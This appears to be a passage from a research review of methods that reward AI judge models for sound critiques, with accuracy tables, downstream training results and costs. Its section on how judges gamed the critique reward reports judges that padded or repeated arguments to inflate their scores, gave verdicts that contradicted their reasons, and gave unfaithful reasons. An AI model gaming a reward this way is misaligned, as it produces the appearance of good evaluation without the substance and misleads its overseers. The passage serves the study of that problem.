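| Critique | Outcome only | RM-NLHF | Rationale Consistency | R-Align |
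|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct verdict | +0.58 | +0.90 | +0.98 | +1.00 |
| Unsound, lucky verdict | +0.58 | −0.30 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| Unsound, wrong verdict | −1.73 | −1.51 | −1.26 | −1.00 |

Training makes the lucky critiques more likely with the outcome reward and less likely with the other three, although in RM-NLHF this depends on λ. If λ were 0.5, the lucky critiques would get an advantage of zero.

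The strict rule has a drawback on hard pairs. If none of the eight critiques passes the audit, every R-Align reward is 0 and the judge learns nothing from that pair. An RM-NLHF judge would still learn which verdicts were right.

Sun and colleagues collect eight judgments of each pair of answers before training and score them with DeCert, rather than using a reward during training. They then build examples that match a better judgment with a worse one. A correct verdict always outranks a wrong one. If all eight verdicts are correct, they match the judgment that has the best critique with the one that has the worst, but only if their scores differ by more than 0.25. The judge learns from these examples through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one.

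About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs contain two correct verdicts. An outcome reward would provide no training signal on these pairs, because both judgments would receive the same reward.

### Does the judge itself get better?

All four teams report better verdicts than their outcome-only controls, but the size of the gain varies widely.

| Method | Judge | Measure | Outcome only | Critiques count too |
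|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Rationale Consistency | Qwen3-14B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Rationale Consistency | Qwen3-30B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| R-Align | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
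| DeCert | Llama-3.1-8B | Right in both orders on JudgeBench | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| DeCert | Qwen3-8B | Right in both orders on JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8% for its full method, but the seven benchmark scores beside it average 63.4%. The bonus therefore added 1.9 points, rather than the 3.2 implied by the printed average. It improved scores on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, even though the human critiques came only from HelpSteer3.

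The gains for Rationale Consistency are the largest. Rewarding good reasons raised accuracy by 3.1 points for the 14B judge and 2.2 for the 30B on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges detect subtle errors and aren't swayed by differences in style. On JudgeBench, the gains were 9.1 and 6.3 points. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the smaller gain is near the limit of what chance could produce. The 30B judge's largest improvement, from 76.2% to 95.2% on coding, comes from eight more correct verdicts out of 42.

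Sun and colleagues report a gain of up to 14.8 points in position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders. That figure compares their trained Llama judge, which scored 60.0% on HelpSteer3, with untrained Llama, which scored 45.2%. Supervised training on selected judgments had already raised accuracy to 54.1% before DPO. The comparison with outcome-only training in the table is fairer, and it shows gains of 3.5 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen3-8B. On RM-Bench, adding the training pairs with two correct verdicts raised Llama's position-consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9%.

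GPT-4o wrote three of the eight judgments in each DeCert set, and it is much larger than the model being trained. If GPT-4o's critiques tended to score higher, the preference pairs would teach the judge both to write sound critiques and to imitate GPT-4o. The outcome-only control draws on the same judgments but ignores critique quality, so it would teach less imitation.

R-Align barely changed accuracy on HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference, but it changed the critiques a great deal, as measured by the share of correct verdicts with a failing critique.

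| Judge | Benchmark | Outcome only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| 8B | PPE-Preference | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| 14B | PPE-Preference | 45.7% | 26.9% |

A judge is likely to improve on a measure that resembles its training reward, so tests on unfamiliar material are more informative. Wang, Liu and colleagues based their critique reward on reasons from HelpSteer3, and their judge's Rationale Consistency on that dataset rose from 0.251 before training to 0.372. On creative writing, where different annotators wrote the reasons, it rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. But training on outcomes alone lowered that score to 0.168, so the critique reward at least prevented a large decline.

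The DeCert judges also did better on a measure not used in their training. Their critiques matched more of the expert reasons in HelpSteer3-Atomic, with an average precision of 0.262, compared with 0.221 when the pairs of correct verdicts were left out of training. Sun and colleagues also edited one answer to change an important issue, then checked whether the new critique took the change into account. Llama's critiques did so in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% afterwards. This is some evidence that the critiques respond to the answers, though it doesn't show that the critiques determine the verdict.

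Two later studies found similar benefits with other rewards. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, had judges write a list of criteria and name a winner on each before giving a final verdict. A separate model judged each criterion separately, without seeing the final verdict, and the judge received a higher reward when the two agreed. On HelpSteer3, outcome-only training raised accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered a measure modelled on Rationale Consistency from 30.2% to 27.4%. With the extra rewards, accuracy rose to 76.7% and the consistency measure to 35.3%. The outcome-only result confirms in a third group of judges that verdicts can improve while critiques get worse.

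Li and colleagues at Tsinghua compared several of these methods on the same two starting models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. Their own method, EnGRICH, beat outcome-only training, RM-NLHF and the Rationale Consistency reward on seven benchmarks. But the comparison can't show which reward would work best with equal data. The Rationale Consistency reward needs reasons from humans, so its judge trained on only 12,000 pairs, while the RM-NLHF and EnGRICH judges trained on 60,000.

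EnGRICH also addresses pairs for which every verdict in a group is wrong. All the rewards are then 0, so the judge has nothing to learn from. The training procedure shows the judge which key points one of its critiques missed or misstated and asks it to try again, without revealing the right verdict. If the new attempt picks the better answer, it replaces the old one.

### Do the models they train get better?

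Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained two copies of the same small reasoning model for 100 steps, each with a different 7B judge. One judge had been trained with RM-NLHF and the other on verdicts alone. The researchers then compared the copies on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests for which AI judges choose between answers. The copy trained with the RM-NLHF judge won 52.3% of comparisons, lost 39.4% and tied the rest. All four AI judges favoured it, by margins from 5.5 points (Qwen3-Max) to 23.3 (Gemini 3 Pro). Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

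The same team had the judges choose the best of several programs a model wrote for each problem in HumanEval+. This involves no further training, but tests decide whether a program works, so no AI judge can distort the score.

| Programs to choose from | Outcome-only judge | RM-NLHF judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no choice) | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

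A judge that picked at random would stay at about 77.1%. The outcome-only judge did no better, however many programs it could choose from. With eight programs to choose from, the RM-NLHF judge picked a correct one for 18 more of the 164 problems. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, 67.6% to 66.0% with eight solutions to choose from.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a 30B model with their judge and with an outcome-only judge, again using Arena-Hard v2 to compare the results.

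| Model | Hard requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a judge | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Outcome-only judge | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Judge also rewarded for its reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The 95% intervals for the last two models don't overlap on creative writing, but they do on hard requests. Training with the outcome-only judge still produced about three-quarters of the creative-writing improvement, even though that judge's critiques had become noticeably worse.

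Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative requests often have constraints, such as a word limit or a required element, that a superficial judge fails to check. A model could then win comparisons while ignoring those constraints. This fits the slogan example, where o3-mini accepted a heading instead of counting the characters. However, the team didn't test whether their trained model followed more constraints.

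Lai and colleagues tested more kinds of task. In this table, the mathematics and science column averages two sets of AIME contest problems and the GPQA science questions, and the general chat column averages WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge. Each row shows the same Qwen3-8B model after training with a different judge.

| Judge | Maths and science | Coding | Instruction following | General chat | Average of all eight tests |
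|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, no judge training | 67.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome only | 63.6 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 66.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, no judge training | 66.6 | 50.5 | 29.6 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome only | 65.8 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 68.0 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

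Models trained with the R-Align judges scored higher on average than those trained with the outcome-only judges, by 2.1 points with the 8B judges and 2.3 with the 14B judges. The two 8B judges had nearly the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, so accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference between their models. The 14B judges were also level on PPE-Preference, but the R-Align judge was 3.9 points more accurate on RewardBench 2.

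Lai and colleagues overstate the results when they describe consistent gains in science, coding, instruction following and general tasks. Every judge left the model worse at mathematics and science than it had been before training, and R-Align only made the loss smaller than outcome-only training did. The model trained with the 8B R-Align judge was also the worst in the table at following instructions. At 14B, the R-Align judge's model was slightly worse at coding than the outcome-only judge's.

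The clearest gains are in general chat, where AI judges do the scoring, so the gains may partly reflect those judges' preferences. AIME scores are more objective, but each contest set has only 30 problems, which makes each problem worth 3.3 points.

Chen and colleagues also report higher win rates on Arena-Hard and another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, for models trained with their judge. Sun and colleagues didn't train any models with DeCert's judges, so the evidence for that method covers only the judges themselves.

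### Sound reasons, or just more information?

A judge rewarded for its critiques receives information that an outcome-only judge does not. This information comes from human comments in RM-NLHF and Rationale Consistency, and from Gemini 3 Pro in R-Align. Better results could therefore come from the extra information rather than from the soundness of the critiques.

Li and colleagues at Tsinghua ran a partial test by comparing EnGRICH with a judge trained to imitate the human critiques, without any reward. EnGRICH was more accurate, so exposure to human reasons wasn't enough to produce the whole gain in accuracy. None of the teams ran the equivalent test on the models that judges train. One could reward a judge for matching the critique of a different pair of answers, which would supply similar language without relevant reasons, and then check whether models trained with that judge still improved.

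Some research suggests that a judge's critique matters less than these results imply. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained models on open-ended medical and scientific questions, and judges that gave the verdict before the critique generally produced the best models. The study suggests that this order may keep weaker judges from following their own inaccurate critiques to a wrong verdict.

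In the same study, the judges that trained the best models made finer distinctions between answers and were more stable. They weren't uniformly more accurate, and their critiques didn't agree with their verdicts more often. The study compared ratings with true-or-false judgments, so its findings may not apply fully to pairwise judges. It also measured whether critiques agreed with verdicts, which is a weaker requirement than soundness. A judge that praises bullet points and then picks the answer with bullet points is consistent, even if the bullet points don't make that answer better.

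*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before their verdict with judges that give only a verdict, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger verdict-only judges trained better models, even when the judge was bigger than the 4-billion-parameter model it was training. Size helped less consistently when judges reasoned first. A judge can evidently train a model well without writing a critique, as long as its verdicts depend on real differences in quality. The study also found that training a judge too long for accuracy on fixed benchmarks can make it less useful as a reward.

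These findings are compatible with the experiments on critique rewards. Rewarding a judge for good reasons may help mainly because it trains the judge to look for real faults, which improves its verdicts on new answers. The model being trained would then benefit from the better verdicts without being given the critiques.

### How judges gamed the critique reward

Rewarding a judge for its critiques gives it new ways to earn points without judging well. When Wang and colleagues at Alibaba rewarded recall, the judge padded its critiques, because each extra argument was another chance of a match and carried no penalty. Its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell.

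F1 penalized padding, but after longer training the judge began to repeat the same argument instead. Its critiques became very long and its critique reward rose unreasonably high, while its verdicts got worse.

Repetition can defeat a rule that each argument may match only once. Suppose the human critique lists three errors in answer B: a wrong date, a wrong name and a wrong place. If the judge writes "B is inaccurate" once, that sentence can match only one of the errors, so the F1 is 2 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.5, which fails. If the judge writes it three times, a careless auditor may match each copy to a different error and get an F1 of 1. The auditor's initial check for repetition is meant to prevent this.

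Rationale Consistency uses a similar one-to-one rule, so a judge could in principle get around it too by repeating reasons. Its training reward, average precision, also has the same weakness as recall, because it doesn't fall when a judge adds irrelevant reasons at the end of its list, and it rises if one of them matches. Wang, Liu and colleagues limit the number of reasons when they test judges but not when they train them. They don't report that their judges exploited this weakness, though judges might learn to with longer training.

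Rewarding the reasons alone caused another problem. The judge listed reasons and then gave a verdict that contradicted them, because nothing in the reward depended on the verdict. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the outcome reward removes this incentive, since even an excellent list gets no reward if the verdict is wrong.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba tested the same safeguard by giving the critique bonus for wrong verdicts too. Average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the critique score stagnated or declined late in training. Using only the second model's predicted reward worked slightly better than the combined reward for one starting model, but for another it cut accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 52.0% to 35.6%.

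Chen and colleagues' method has no such condition, as the judge earns credit for its verdicts on individual criteria even if its final verdict is wrong. The judge could also write criteria that are easy to judge rather than important. To counter this, training favours text that becomes more likely when the model can see a good reference list of criteria.

None of these measures makes the critique faithful. The judge described earlier, which always picks the longer answer but finds sound reasons for its correct verdicts, would still do well under all four main methods.

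### What the extra checking costs

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how long one training step takes with each reward.

| Judge | Outcome only | RM-NLHF, one task after another | RM-NLHF, tasks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 156 seconds | 289 seconds | 196 seconds |
| 32B | 655 seconds | 874 seconds | 766 seconds |

In the parallel version, the auditor grades finished critiques while the judge is still writing others. This reduces the extra time to 26% for the 7B judge and 17% for the 32B. Over the 1,200 steps of the main training run on 32 GPUs, that adds about 13 hours for the 7B judge and 37 for the 32B.

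The team also has to pay for an outside model, GPT-5 mini, to compare critiques. Each step uses 256 pairs with eight critiques each, and about 22% of the training pairs have human comments. If the steps sample all pairs equally, the full run needs roughly half a million comparisons.

DeCert avoids most of this computation during training by scoring the critiques once beforehand, and Sun and colleagues needed only four GPUs. But the judge learns from a fixed set of critiques, most of which Qwen3-8B wrote before training, so it gets no feedback on the new mistakes it makes as it changes.
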